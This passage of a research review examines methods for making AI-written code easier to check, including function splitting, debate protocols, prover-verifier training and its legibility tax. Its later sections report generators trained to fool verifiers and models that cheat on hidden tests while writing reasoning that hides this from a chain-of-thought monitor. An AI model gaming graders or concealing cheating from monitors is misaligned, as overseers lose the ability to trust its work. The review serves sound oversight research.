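where $A_d$ is the divided program, $A_d^t$ is the version that the person has after working on it for time $t$, and eval is the share of tests that this version passes. The assistive value is the area under the curve of quality over repair time. Suppose a program starts out passing 40% of its tests and $T$ is 30 minutes. If one split lets a person fix it completely after 10 minutes, its value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. If another split delays the fix until minute 25, its value is 15. A program that nobody improves scores 12.

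To learn which splits have a high value, Wen and colleagues timed people repairing several divided versions of each program and asked them how each division had helped or hindered. They used the results to select five pairs, each with a better and a worse split of the same program. These pairs serve as examples in GPT-4's prompts for three steps, none of which changes the model's weights. GPT-4 first predicts what a person would criticise about a basic split. It then revises the split to answer that criticism, producing several candidates, and finally picks the one it predicts people will repair fastest.

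A rewrite could also change what the program does, so the researchers ran the original and divided versions on the test cases and rejected any split whose outputs differed. If eight retries also failed, they kept the original. This check can miss changes that affect only untested inputs. The researchers rewrote finished programs because GPT-4 solved slightly fewer problems when it had to write divided code from the start.

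Thirty Python programmers spent 177 hours on the study. Eleven were experts, six of them medallists in national or international olympiads, and the other 19 could rarely solve the hardest problems on a popular practice site. On 30 problems that GPT-4 had failed, non-experts fully repaired 30.0% of the original programs and 63.3% of the divided ones, while experts repaired 56.7% and 90%. Non-experts with divided programs did about as well as experts with the original ones. Dividing the programs also made non-experts 3.3 times faster, as they needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to get the average program to pass 68% of its tests. Nearly all the benefit came from hard problems, and dividing the program made little difference where non-experts needed less than 25 minutes anyway.

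These effects are large, but repairing code is different from grading it. Every program in the human study was wrong, so the study couldn't measure whether people would wrongly reject correct code less often. Participants could submit attempts until a program passed all the hidden tests, so they knew when they had finished, whereas a grader never sees the ground truth. Wen and colleagues also note that they didn't test subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

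### Which splits help

Participants' comments suggest that some divisions worked because a good split can expose mistakes in the overall plan as well as inside the pieces. In one program, GPT-4 had put two special cases in their own functions, `check_zero_piles` and `check_same_piles`, and people quickly noticed that a third case was missing. In another, a function called `toggle_doors` only called `toggle_single_door` on each door in turn. This exposed the bug immediately, because the doors in the problem affect one another.

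People repaired programs split by a fixed rule less successfully than programs with the learned splits. The rule turned every `if` statement and every loop into a separate function, which produced the most functions and the lowest cyclomatic complexity of any method. A reward based on complexity would therefore have favoured the fixed rule over the learned splits, though it would at least discourage the long functions without helpers that the two-test reward had produced.

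Asking people which split they prefer doesn't reliably identify the more useful one either. When programmers compared two splits without repairing them, the majority choice of three people had the higher assistive value 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Choosing the less complex program gave 48.4%. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 62.5% after seeing examples of real repairs, and GPT-4 reached 78.1%. Developers who want to reward useful structure therefore need to measure people as they repair code, or use a model that has learned from such measurements.

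Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned Code-LLaMA-13B, a much smaller open model, to imitate the learned splits. Their ranking model scored its splits higher than GPT-4's basic ones, but they didn't confirm this with people. They also didn't use reinforcement learning, so they didn't train a generator directly on assistive value.

### What the model graders' scores mean

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to judge whether its own programs were correct. The table shows how accurately it judged each version, along with two measures of the programs' structure on APPS. Code-Contests is another collection of contest problems.

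| Version | Functions per program | Average complexity | Accuracy on APPS | Accuracy on Code-Contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 5.5 | 10.2% | 26.7% |
| Split by fixed rule | 4.5 | 2.0 | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| Basic split | 2.8 | 2.5 | 32.7% | 53.1% |
| Learned split | 3.1 | 2.4 | 42.9% | 62.5% |

A weaker grader, GPT-3.5-Turbo, went from 6.1% to 22.4% on APPS with the learned splits.

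The meaning of these gains depends on how many of the judged programs were correct, which has to be inferred. GPT-4 solved 18.3% of the APPS problems and 6.3% of the Code-Contests problems. If the graders judged all of its programs, a grader that always answered "wrong" would have scored about 82% and 94%, far above every figure in the table. But on the same assumption, a grader that accepted everything would have scored 18.3% on APPS, and both models scored lower than that on the original programs. To score that low, they would have had to reject many of the correct programs while accepting nearly all the wrong ones.

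A likelier explanation is that they judged only wrong programs, at least on APPS. The researchers used 120 APPS problems, so GPT-4 had written 98 wrong programs, and five of the six APPS accuracies match a whole number of programs out of 98. The Code-Contests figures fit this explanation less well.

"Accuracy" here may mean the share of wrong programs that the grader rejects. If so, the learned splits cut the share of wrong programs that GPT-4 accepted on APPS from about 90% to 57%, and the share that GPT-3.5-Turbo accepted from about 94% to 78%. That would be a real improvement in catching ordinary mistakes, although the weaker grader would still accept more than three quarters of the wrong programs. It also wouldn't show whether the graders had become better at telling right programs from wrong ones or had just become more likely to reject any program, since more functions give a grader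 more places to suspect a fault.

### Correct pieces, wrong whole

A grader who approves every piece may still approve a faulty program. Here is the interval task again, divided into two functions:

```python
def share_point(a, b):
    """Whether a and b share a point, where a starts first.
    Each interval includes its start but not its end."""
    return b[0] < a[1]

def merge(intervals):
    """Merge closed intervals that share a point."""
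    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and share_point(merged[-1], (start, end)):
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The first function matches its comment. If intervals exclude their ends, [1,2] and [2,3] have no point in common, and the strict comparison is right. The second function would also be correct if `share_point` treated intervals as closed. Used together, the two functions fail to merge touching intervals. A test of `share_point` alone would pass, and so would a test of `merge` with a stand-in for `share_point` that treats intervals as closed. The fault is that the two comments are inconsistent, and a grader who judges the functions one at a time has no reason to compare them.

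The grader therefore has to check each call as well as each function, to see whether the called function does what the caller assumes. Formal specifications can automate this check. When one Dafny method calls another, Dafny relies on the called method's specification, so a proof of `merge` would fail if the specification of `share_point` excluded the ends. Without such specifications, the grader has to rely on comments, which may be missing or false.

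Even strong reviewers find such faults harder to catch. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI review agents on bugs that people had found in real pull requests. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs in 1,000 open-source pull requests within its five most serious comments. An agent based on Opus 4.6 had caught 47.7% five months earlier. But the agents were worse at bugs that required reasoning beyond the immediate code, and much worse on a company's private repositories, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the rest of the project. Some agents also trusted misleading comments and descriptions. These reviewers could search the whole repository, which a small model shown one function at a time can't do.

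### Smaller pull requests

Developers can also divide a change into several pull requests. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 28 professional developers and graduate students. Half reviewed a new feature and an unrelated restructuring in one pull request, and the other half reviewed them in separate ones. The changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted bugs.

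| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

Splitting the change reduced false alarms but didn't help people find bugs. It may have improved the completeness of checking, but there was no sign that it improved soundness. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect on bugs found, and 100 lines is not a large change. Splitting might help more when reviewers would otherwise lose focus.

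Larger datasets suggest that reviewers do run out of attention. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file received any review comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would multiply the odds by $0.913^{10}$, or about 0.40, reducing a 50% chance of a comment to 29%. Rahman et al. also cite an experiment with 106 participants, in which reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last.

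A review comment doesn't necessarily catch a bug, however. Rahman and colleagues also recorded whether each file later appeared in a bug-fixing change, and files with more comments were no less likely to appear in one. The share of files that did was lowest for pull requests of around ten files and higher for both very small and very large ones. They suggest that a very small pull request may lack the context a reviewer needs, which is also the difficulty with judging `share_point` alone. The measure is crude, since well over half of all files later appeared in a bug fix. Projects may also use small pull requests for code that is already troublesome.

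AI reviewers also do worse on larger changes. Yang and colleagues found that they were less likely to detect bugs in larger and more mixed pull requests, after accounting for other features of the project, the change and the bug. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), every agent found a smaller share of security flaws in changes that touched more than five files, although the difference wasn't statistically clear for two agents. Neither result comes from splitting a change and reviewing it again, so the kind of work that needs a large change may explain part of the effect.

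Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a much larger decline. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of faults found with the share of complaints that were justified. It fell from 0.657 on changes under 10 lines to 0.043 on changes over 150. But the small changes were mostly artificial bugs planted in short templates, while the large ones were real pull requests, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of realism.

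Merge rates are even weaker evidence about accuracy, because a reviewer may reject a large change to avoid reading it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes two studies in which projects merged larger changes from coding agents less often. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found no significant link between merging and the number of files changed, though each additional commit lowered the odds of merging by about 5%.

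Getting agents to submit smaller changes is mostly left to their users. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that agents tend to produce extensive changes when given broad instructions, and advises developers to assign small, self-contained tasks or ask for a sequence of small pull requests. Training can also reduce the size of a change, as Damani and colleagues showed by using a discriminator for bug fixes. That worked because a bug fix has a natural size. For new features, an agent could easily earn a reward for small pull requests by cutting a 1,000-line change into 20 fragments that nobody can judge separately. The reward would have to depend on whether each piece makes sense and can be tested on its own.

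### When nobody can find the faulty piece

The mismatch between `share_point` and `merge` is easy to locate once someone looks for it. Research on debate deals with a harder case, in which people know something is wrong but can't find where. In a recursive debate, one model breaks its answer into smaller claims and an opponent chooses one to challenge. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a weak judge to decide.

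*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large pull request could work. The reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a library call. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the pull request.

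This only works if the reviewer knows which claim to challenge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano studied debates between people, mostly about physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a huge number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number $X$ and none above it. One of those two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which, and dividing the ranges further doesn't help.

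Code is often easier to check because people can run it. If an input produces a wrong output, a reviewer can trace the calculation to the first wrong intermediate result. But the reviewer must know what each unit should return to recognise that result as wrong, and the generator chose the units. Without a failing input, as with a security flaw that only an attacker would trigger, the reviewer may have to pick units at random. If one of 1,000 functions is faulty, inspecting 20 gives a 2% chance of finding it.

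Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument if it is small enough that a search would find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Large programs usually meet neither condition, since one wrong comparison can make the whole program wrong.

Brown-Cohen and other researchers had earlier proposed a protocol that avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. For a pull request, the coder would have to document how every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Their newer protocol keeps the recursion but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. A *prover* divides its claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives each one a probability $p$ of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too low ($a = 1$) or too high ($a = -1$), or declines to bet ($a = 0$). Apart from a scaling factor, its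 reward is

$$a\,(z - p),$$

where $z$ is 1 if the subclaim turns out to be true and 0 if it is false. In the last round, a human judge decides. In earlier rounds, $z$ depends on the estimator's own probabilities for the next level of subclaims.

Suppose a program has ten units, exactly one of which is faulty, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each unit a 90% chance of being correct. If the prover picks a unit and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. If all ten units are correct and the estimator still answers 90%, the same bet always gains 0.1. The prover can therefore gain on average when the program is correct, but not when it has hidden a fault so well that it can't find the fault either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which an honest estimator can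 avoid losing on average using not much more computation than the prover.

The protocol achieves this soundness by rejecting some correct work. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion only slightly. Formally, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion may change with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, so a smaller $\rho$ means more stability. For a majority vote in which two thirds of the evidence points one way, $\rho$ is 4. When a program works only if all $q$ of its units do, $\rho$ is $q$, because a different unit could be the faulty one each time.

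The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With three levels, that is about 0.004 for the majority vote and 0.0001 for a program with ten subclaims at each level. The estimator has to be precise enough to detect such small margins. The proven bound on its computation grows as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims, which is a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims. These results are theoretical, and the researchers haven't trained a code generator this way.

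They suggest that a coding model could make its argument more stable by providing many tests. No single test would need to be conclusive, and the case for the program could still hold if a few were bad. This depends on the tests failing for different reasons, so adding tests wouldn't help if they all shared one misreading of the request.

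## How much capability does checkability cost?

Every method described so far requires code to be easy to check as well as correct, and a generator that has to meet both requirements may solve fewer tasks. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the "legibility tax", a term they adapted from *alignment tax*, which covers any performance lost, or extra time or money spent, in making an AI system behave as intended.

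*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) divides alignment taxes into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with a model that skipped the extra training. A development tax is the effort and money spent on that training, including researchers' time, compute and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. The legibility tax is a performance tax, but prover-verifier training also incurs the other two, because developers have to train a verifier and run several rounds in sequence.

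Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computation an aligned model needs, when it is used, to match an unaligned model's performance. If the aligned model needs two attempts at every task to do as well as the unaligned model does in one, the tax is 100%. He thinks even a 10% tax could be prohibitive for a company with close competitors, but using ten or a hundred times as much computation might be acceptable when AI systems do alignment research.

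### Twenty points in school mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues show their accuracies as curves, which Kim and Lee read as about 60% after prover-verifier training and about 80% after training for correctness alone. If failures were independent, two attempts at 60% accuracy would include at least one correct solution 84% of the time. By Leike's measure, the tax could then be below 100%, provided something could always pick out the correct attempt. A weaker grader can't do that reliably, and models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems.

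A less accurate generator also gives the grader more wrong solutions to catch. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions are correct, about 8% of the accepted ones are wrong. If only 60% are correct and the grader is no better, that figure rises to 18%. To bring it back down to 8%, the grader would have to accept only about 11% of wrong solutions. A checkable generator that loses 20 points of accuracy therefore has to make the grader much more accurate before the accepted work is any safer.

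The 20-point gap may overstate how much capability is lost to checkability. Kirchner and colleagues warn that their estimate of the trade-off may be "overly pessimistic" because they trained the prover to make its working legible, and it uses that same working to find the answer. The helpful role also lost accuracy towards the end of each round, possibly because it shares its weights with the sneaky role. The gap also depends on when training stops. An earlier version of the correctness-only model would have been less accurate but more legible, and the researchers knew of no principled way to choose a version.

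They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a legible proof. This would protect accuracy and avoid putting pressure on the first model's reasoning. They feared that such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions in its reasoning.

### Solving first, translating afterwards

Kim and Lee trained a *solver*, based on the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-7b-chat, to answer school mathematics problems correctly, and then froze it. A *translator*, based on the same model, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier.

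This division of labour fits their narrower definition of completeness, which requires the verifier to accept every correct translation but doesn't require the solver to be right every time. Soundness still requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution. A third condition, *faithfulness*, requires the translation to have the same final answer as the solver's solution.

During training, the translator plays a faithful role or a sneaky one. In the sneaky role it also receives the right answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem. Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, the equilibria of this game are exactly the cases in which all three conditions hold.

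A difficulty arises when the solver is wrong, because a faithful translator then has to present a wrong answer. Under the reward in the theorem, it still earns more by being convincing, so both roles end up trying to fool the verifier. The reward used in training is different. The researchers standardise the verifier's scores within each batch of translations to have mean 0 and variance 1. A faithful translation with standardised score $v'$ then earns

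$$R = \begin{cases} v' & \text{if } v' > 0 \text{ and the solver is right,}\\ -v' & \text{if } v' > 0 \text{ and the solver is wrong,}\\ -2 & \text{if } v' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

A translation that changes the answer also earns −2.

If four translations of a wrong solution have standardised scores of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, their rewards are −1.34, −0.45, −2 and −2. As intended, the most convincing translation gets a lower reward than the mildly convincing one, but both get higher rewards than the two unconvincing ones. This holds for any batch of four, because no standardised score in a batch that small can exceed about 1.73. The reward therefore discourages very persuasive versions of wrong answers but doesn't encourage the translator to make the error obvious, which would help a grader more.

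The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training, as reproduced by Kim and Lee | 22.3% |

The difference between 57.0% and 56.9% is one problem. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The sneaky role needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests the verifier had become harder to fool.

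### What the translation result leaves open

The tax is almost zero largely because of the design. The translator receives the solver's final answer in its instructions and is instructed to end with it. Copying a number preserves accuracy regardless of the steps before it, and a translation counts as faithful even if it replaces sound reasoning with bad reasoning.

The benefit therefore depends on whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee ran no human study, but they observed that translations generally became shorter and more structured. One of their examples shows why this is weak evidence that checking became easier. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The trained solver wrote out the final sum, 42 + 126 = 168. The last-round faithful translation calculates 126 for today and then gives the answer 168 without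 showing the addition. The sneaky translation contains the same two steps but gives the answer 126. A reader has to supply the missing step to tell which translation is correct.

The 22.3% is also a weak baseline. In the ordinary method, the prover had to solve each problem in the same text that the verifier read, whereas the translator started from a finished solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of prior reasoning may have been another main cause of the tax. Their reproduction also used different models and training algorithms from the original, and it ended after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. It finished about 35 points below the correctness-only solver, compared with about 20 in the original, so comparing the translator with this baseline probably exaggerates how much translation reduces the tax.

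The models are small and old, and the problems come from school mathematics. A preliminary attempt with a half-billion-parameter verifier produced little visible improvement in legibility, consistent with the earlier finding that a verifier can be too weak to be useful. Translation also replaces some of the loss in accuracy with extra computation. If the translation is as long as the solution, the system writes twice as much text, which is a tax of roughly 100% by Leike's measure.

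### Rewriting code that already works

The same division of labour is possible in programming. One model writes a program, aiming only for correctness, and a second rewrites it to make it easier for the grader to check. A tool then runs both versions on many inputs and discards the rewrite if any output differs. The first version supplies the expected outputs, so nobody has to work them out. Wen and colleagues did much the same when they had GPT-4 split its finished programs into functions.

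Faithfulness is much harder to achieve for code, because a rewritten program has to behave like the original on every input, while a translator of school mathematics only has to copy one number. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, tested how often models preserve a program's behavior. They told six models to simplify or speed up working Python programs, and to return a program unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely. Dristi and Dwyer then ran each original program and the version the model returned on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs.

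Of the 3,538 rewrites that could be analysed, 26% produced a different output from the original program at least once. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, an open model from Mistral, and was about the same for rewrites meant to simplify the code as for those meant to speed it up. Rewrites of larger programs changed behaviour more often, at a rate of 32% on APPS problems.

The programs' own tests missed 202 of these 933 faulty rewrites. Assuming all the faithful rewrites passed, about 7% of the rewrites that passed behaved differently from the original. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but Dristi and Dwyer didn't reward the models they tested for satisfying a grader, and doing so could cause further changes in behavior.

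Running more inputs reduces the risk but can't eliminate it. If two programs differ on a share $q$ of the inputs that the tool might generate, the chance that $N$ random inputs all miss the difference is

$$(1-q)^N.$$

A test with 2,000 random inputs misses a difference that affects one input in 1,000 about 14% of the time, and misses one that affects one input in 10,000 about 82% of the time. Suppose a model rewrites the repaired version of the tangled interval function as the clear function, but types `<` where `<=` belongs. The two versions give different results only when intervals touch, which almost never happens with random endpoints from a wide range. The tool should therefore try to generate values where a comparison in either program changes its result.

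Testing two programs on well-chosen inputs still leaves infinitely many others untested. Only a proof can establish that the programs agree on every input, and the original program can serve as the specification for that proof. Comparing outputs also won't reveal differences in speed, memory use or side effects such as deleting a file, unless the tool records them.

It also matters which version people run. If they run the original while the grader reads the rewrite, any undetected difference between the two is a fault the grader had no chance to see. If they run the rewrite, it may contain a new fault, but in code the grader has read. If the original was wrong, a faithful rewrite keeps the error, ideally where the grader can find it.

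### Measurements on code

Nobody appears to have measured how much capability a code generator loses when it is trained against a weaker verifier, so the closest evidence comes from methods that aim for readability, structure or proof.

Published results suggest that quality and correctness often improve together, but many studies don't measure both. Kadam reviewed 561 reported improvements in some quality of model-written code. Correctness also improved in 257 of these cases, fell in 27, and was unchanged or mixed in 116. The other 161 had no correctness result. A language model extracted these data, and an audit found enough disagreement that the counts are only approximate. Researchers are also less likely to publish failures.

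Kadam also tested ten methods on up to four models each. In one, an *analyser loop*, automatic tools flag suspicious patterns in the code and the model revises it to remove the warnings. The loop keeps a revision only if it passes the public tests. On HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python functions, the loop lowered correctness on hidden tests by 6.17 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 for Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, but raised it by 3.59 points for the weakest model. The revisions evidently introduced faults into the stronger models' code that the public tests didn't catch.

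These losses may reflect the benchmark more than the method. The models had probably seen HumanEval+ problems in training, and two of the models already solved about 96% of them, so they had little room to improve. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training, none of the methods detectably changed correctness. The margin of error was about 6 points either way, so a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed. But on larger tasks from real code repositories, Opus 5.5 lost between 6.69 and 8.93 points with four of the methods, including the analyser loop.

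The loop's benefits to readers were also doubtful. It removed more than 60% of the maintainability warnings, but a model judge rated the resulting code lower than code chosen from several ordinary attempts with the same number of model calls. Kadam and a colleague at the company that funded the study also rated the programs, without knowing which method had produced each one, and found no clear difference.

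The table brings together the main measurements on code. The tasks and units differ too much for the rows to be ranked.

| Method | Model and task | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for human-looking bug fixes (Damani and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, contest programs | About the same as with a test reward alone |
| Steering comments, names and complexity (Gao and colleagues) | Three open models, choosing among four programs | 0.28% to 0.95% lower at selected settings |
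| Analyser loop (Kadam) | Four models, HumanEval+ | From 9.94 points lower to 3.59 higher |
| Analyser loop (Kadam) | Four models, new contests | No detectable change |
| Fine-tuning for code quality (Kadam) | Gemma 4 31B, HumanEval+ | 7.72 to 10.59 points lower |
| Writing divided code from the start (Wen and colleagues) | GPT-4, contest problems | Slightly fewer problems solved |
| Simplifying or speeding up finished code (Dristi and Dwyer) | Six models, three benchmarks | 26% of rewrites changed behaviour |
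| Writing code, specification and proof (Serbanuta and colleagues) | GPT-5.5, VeriContest | 92% correct code, 5% complete with proof |

Rewarding quality only when the program works, as the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends, can still reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues show that the average reward under their method equals the pass rate multiplied by the passing programs' average style score, which measures how human they look. If a generator passes 65% of the time with an average style score of 0.40, its reward is 0.26. If it moves to a style that scores 0.50 but passes only 60% of the time, its reward rises to 0.30. Their bug-fixing experiment showed no apparent loss of accuracy.

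An extra reward can also increase accuracy. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) trained a model to predict what programs output, and rewarded it for correct intermediate values as well as correct final outputs. The model predicted 91.6% of final outputs correctly, compared with 88.0% when only the final output was rewarded. It also got 80.7% of the intermediate values right. A model that other researchers trained on final answers alone got 63.5% of the intermediate values and 85.6% of the final outputs right. Explanations that trace a program's execution could help both the grader and the model, though this experiment involved reading programs, not writing them.

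*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) similarly found that rewarding models for passing a restricted Turing test improved accuracy on several tasks, including programming. This is partly because a correctness reward often provides no training signal. In 74% to 93% of batches, all four answers earned the same correctness reward, whereas ties under the Turing-test reward were very rare. When two programs were both wrong, the one that passed more checks earned the higher Turing-test reward 62% of the time. This modest preference for the better program gives the generator some direction on tasks it can't yet solve.

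### Speed, computation and reviewers' time

Accuracy scores don't measure how fast the code runs. When Kadam instructed models to write better code and listed speed among the aims, no model's code became measurably more efficient. Gemma 4 31B's score fell by 9.20 points on a benchmark that counts processor instructions. But clear code need not be slower. The clear interval function, for example, is much faster on long lists than the tangled one.

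Extra computation can hide a legibility tax or create an apparent benefit. In Kadam's comparison, much of the methods' gain over a single attempt came from making more attempts. To measure the legibility tax fairly, researchers should therefore give the ordinary generator as many model calls as the checkable one. Selecting among candidates can also reduce correctness. When the best of several programs was chosen partly by its number of warnings, both Gemma models' correctness on HumanEval+ fell as the number of candidates grew.

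Requiring machine-checked proofs reduces capability mainly by leaving tasks unfinished. A developer who accepts only proved programs has to discard correct code whenever the generator can't find a proof or write a specification, as happened with most of GPT-5.5's correct programs on VeriContest. This loss should shrink as models get better at proving. In the meantime, developers can avoid losing these tasks by sending unproved programs to human reviewers, though this adds review time.

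Shorter review time can also justify a substantial legibility tax. Suppose an ordinary generator's programs are right 80% of the time and take ten minutes each to review, while a checkable generator's programs are right 60% of the time and take five minutes. If the reviewer accepts 90% of correct programs from either, an hour of review yields 4.3 correct accepted programs from the ordinary generator and 6.5 from the checkable one. The time saved has to be measured, because additions meant to help reviewers can slow them down, as exact comments did in the study by Kaufman and colleagues.

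## Do these methods hold up when the generator is optimised against the grader?

A grader that is accurate on ordinary code can still fail on code from a generator trained to get its approval. This failure is harder to notice than lost accuracy or slower reviews, because the grader's approval rate rises, as it would if the code were getting better. Lost accuracy and slower reviews show up in ordinary measurements, so developers can weigh them against the benefits of checkable code.

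### Why accuracy before training proves little

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model writes program $y$, $r(y)$ the grader's score, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The generator that does best under this reward writes $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

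Suppose correct programs score 2, but one kind of wrong program scores 3 because it has a feature the grader overrates. The starting model writes one of these for every 1,000 correct programs, so a developer who inspects 200 programs has about an 82% chance of seeing none. With $\beta = 1$, the best generator writes only about three for every 1,000 correct programs. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes about 22 of the wrong programs for every correct one, even though the grader is the same and had a tiny error rate on the starting model's code.

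A real training run may not find a program that exploits the grader, because the generator has to write one by chance before the reward can favour it. Researchers therefore often measure robustness by how many training steps the generator takes to exploit the grader.

The accuracy measured before training can also be too high. In one case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge's instructions on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, agreement was only 51.9%. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes screening model judges before training by predicting which of their known weaknesses a generator would exploit.

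### Attacks on a trained verifier

In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the sneaky role needed more training in later rounds to fool the verifier. That might have been a side effect of sharing weights with the helpful role, so the researchers also trained separate provers only to attack the verifiers. Two of the three kinds of attacker played the sneaky role, one with the signed relative reward and one with the correctness-gated reward. The third was rewarded with the verifier's raw score, whether its solutions were right or wrong.

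A sneaky attacker succeeded when 95% of its solutions were wrong and these scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. The raw-score attacker succeeded when its accuracy fell below 20%.

Attackers generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. When the verifier had one hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the initial round (round 0) succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had one thousandth, both the raw-score attack and the signed relative reward attack could exploit it until round 4. The main human study used provers trained with a verifier of this smaller size, so people's judgements improved over rounds in which a dedicated attacker could still fool the verifier. Code becoming more legible to people therefore doesn't show that the verifier has become sound.

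Surviving 8,000 steps is also far from showing that a verifier is sound. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and say a fuller evaluation would include attacks that use the verifier's internal weights. All the attackers came from one model family and worked on school mathematics, where an automatic check could determine whether an answer was correct. There appear to be no comparable results for code.

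### Rewarding persuasion alone

Kirchner and colleagues also ran the whole training process without roles, rewarding the prover only with the verifier's score. This is close to ordinary training on a reward model. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%. They then gathered correct and wrong solutions from every stage of that run, added them to the verifier's training data and started the next round.

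Refreshing the verifier generally delayed the collapse in accuracy. Verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute benefited most. Some of these eventually withstood the full 8,000 steps, the larger ones after fewer rounds. Verifiers with 0.1% benefited less, and part of the benefit disappeared in later rounds.

This robustness didn't reliably carry over to other attacks. When the researchers attacked the refreshed verifiers with the two sneaky rewards, later verifiers only sometimes lasted longer. Refreshing can even make a verifier easier to fool. With the correctness-gated reward, the sneaky role needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in round 3 than in round 1, and that number didn't start rising until round 5.

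People did not get significantly better at judging solutions from provers trained only to persuade. That result comes from the ten-person pilot with the flawed design, so it doesn't rule out a benefit. In the main study, people improved more clearly when judging solutions from provers that also had to be correct.

### When a monitor penalises the reasoning

A monitor, usually another model, can read the generator's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, for signs of cheating, such as a plan to pass the known tests without solving the task. Developers could penalise the generator whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied this penalty in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*. According to Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, that study showed that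 the penalty can suppress visible evidence of cheating faster than the cheating itself, so the generator continues to cheat but raises fewer alarms.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found the same pattern on simple Python problems. The generator and the monitor both started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the generator on a few examples of cheating so that it would try both honest and dishonest solutions. During reinforcement learning, the generator earned its task reward by passing two tests it could see, while a third stayed hidden. It earned an extra reward when the monitor, which read its reasoning but not its program, judged that the generator wasn't cheating.

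The generator cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps. Then it began to write reasoning that the monitor accepted, and it went back to cheating. An evaluation after 400 steps would have suggested that the monitor had solved the problem.

Two other tasks gave a different result. In one, a faulty checker for hard mathematics problems accepted any negative answer. In the other, the generator translated theorems into Lean statements and earned a reward if they compiled. In both, the generator began to produce reasoning that concealed its cheating even when no monitor contributed to the reward. Adding a monitor to the reward made the concealment worse, although cheating increased more slowly.

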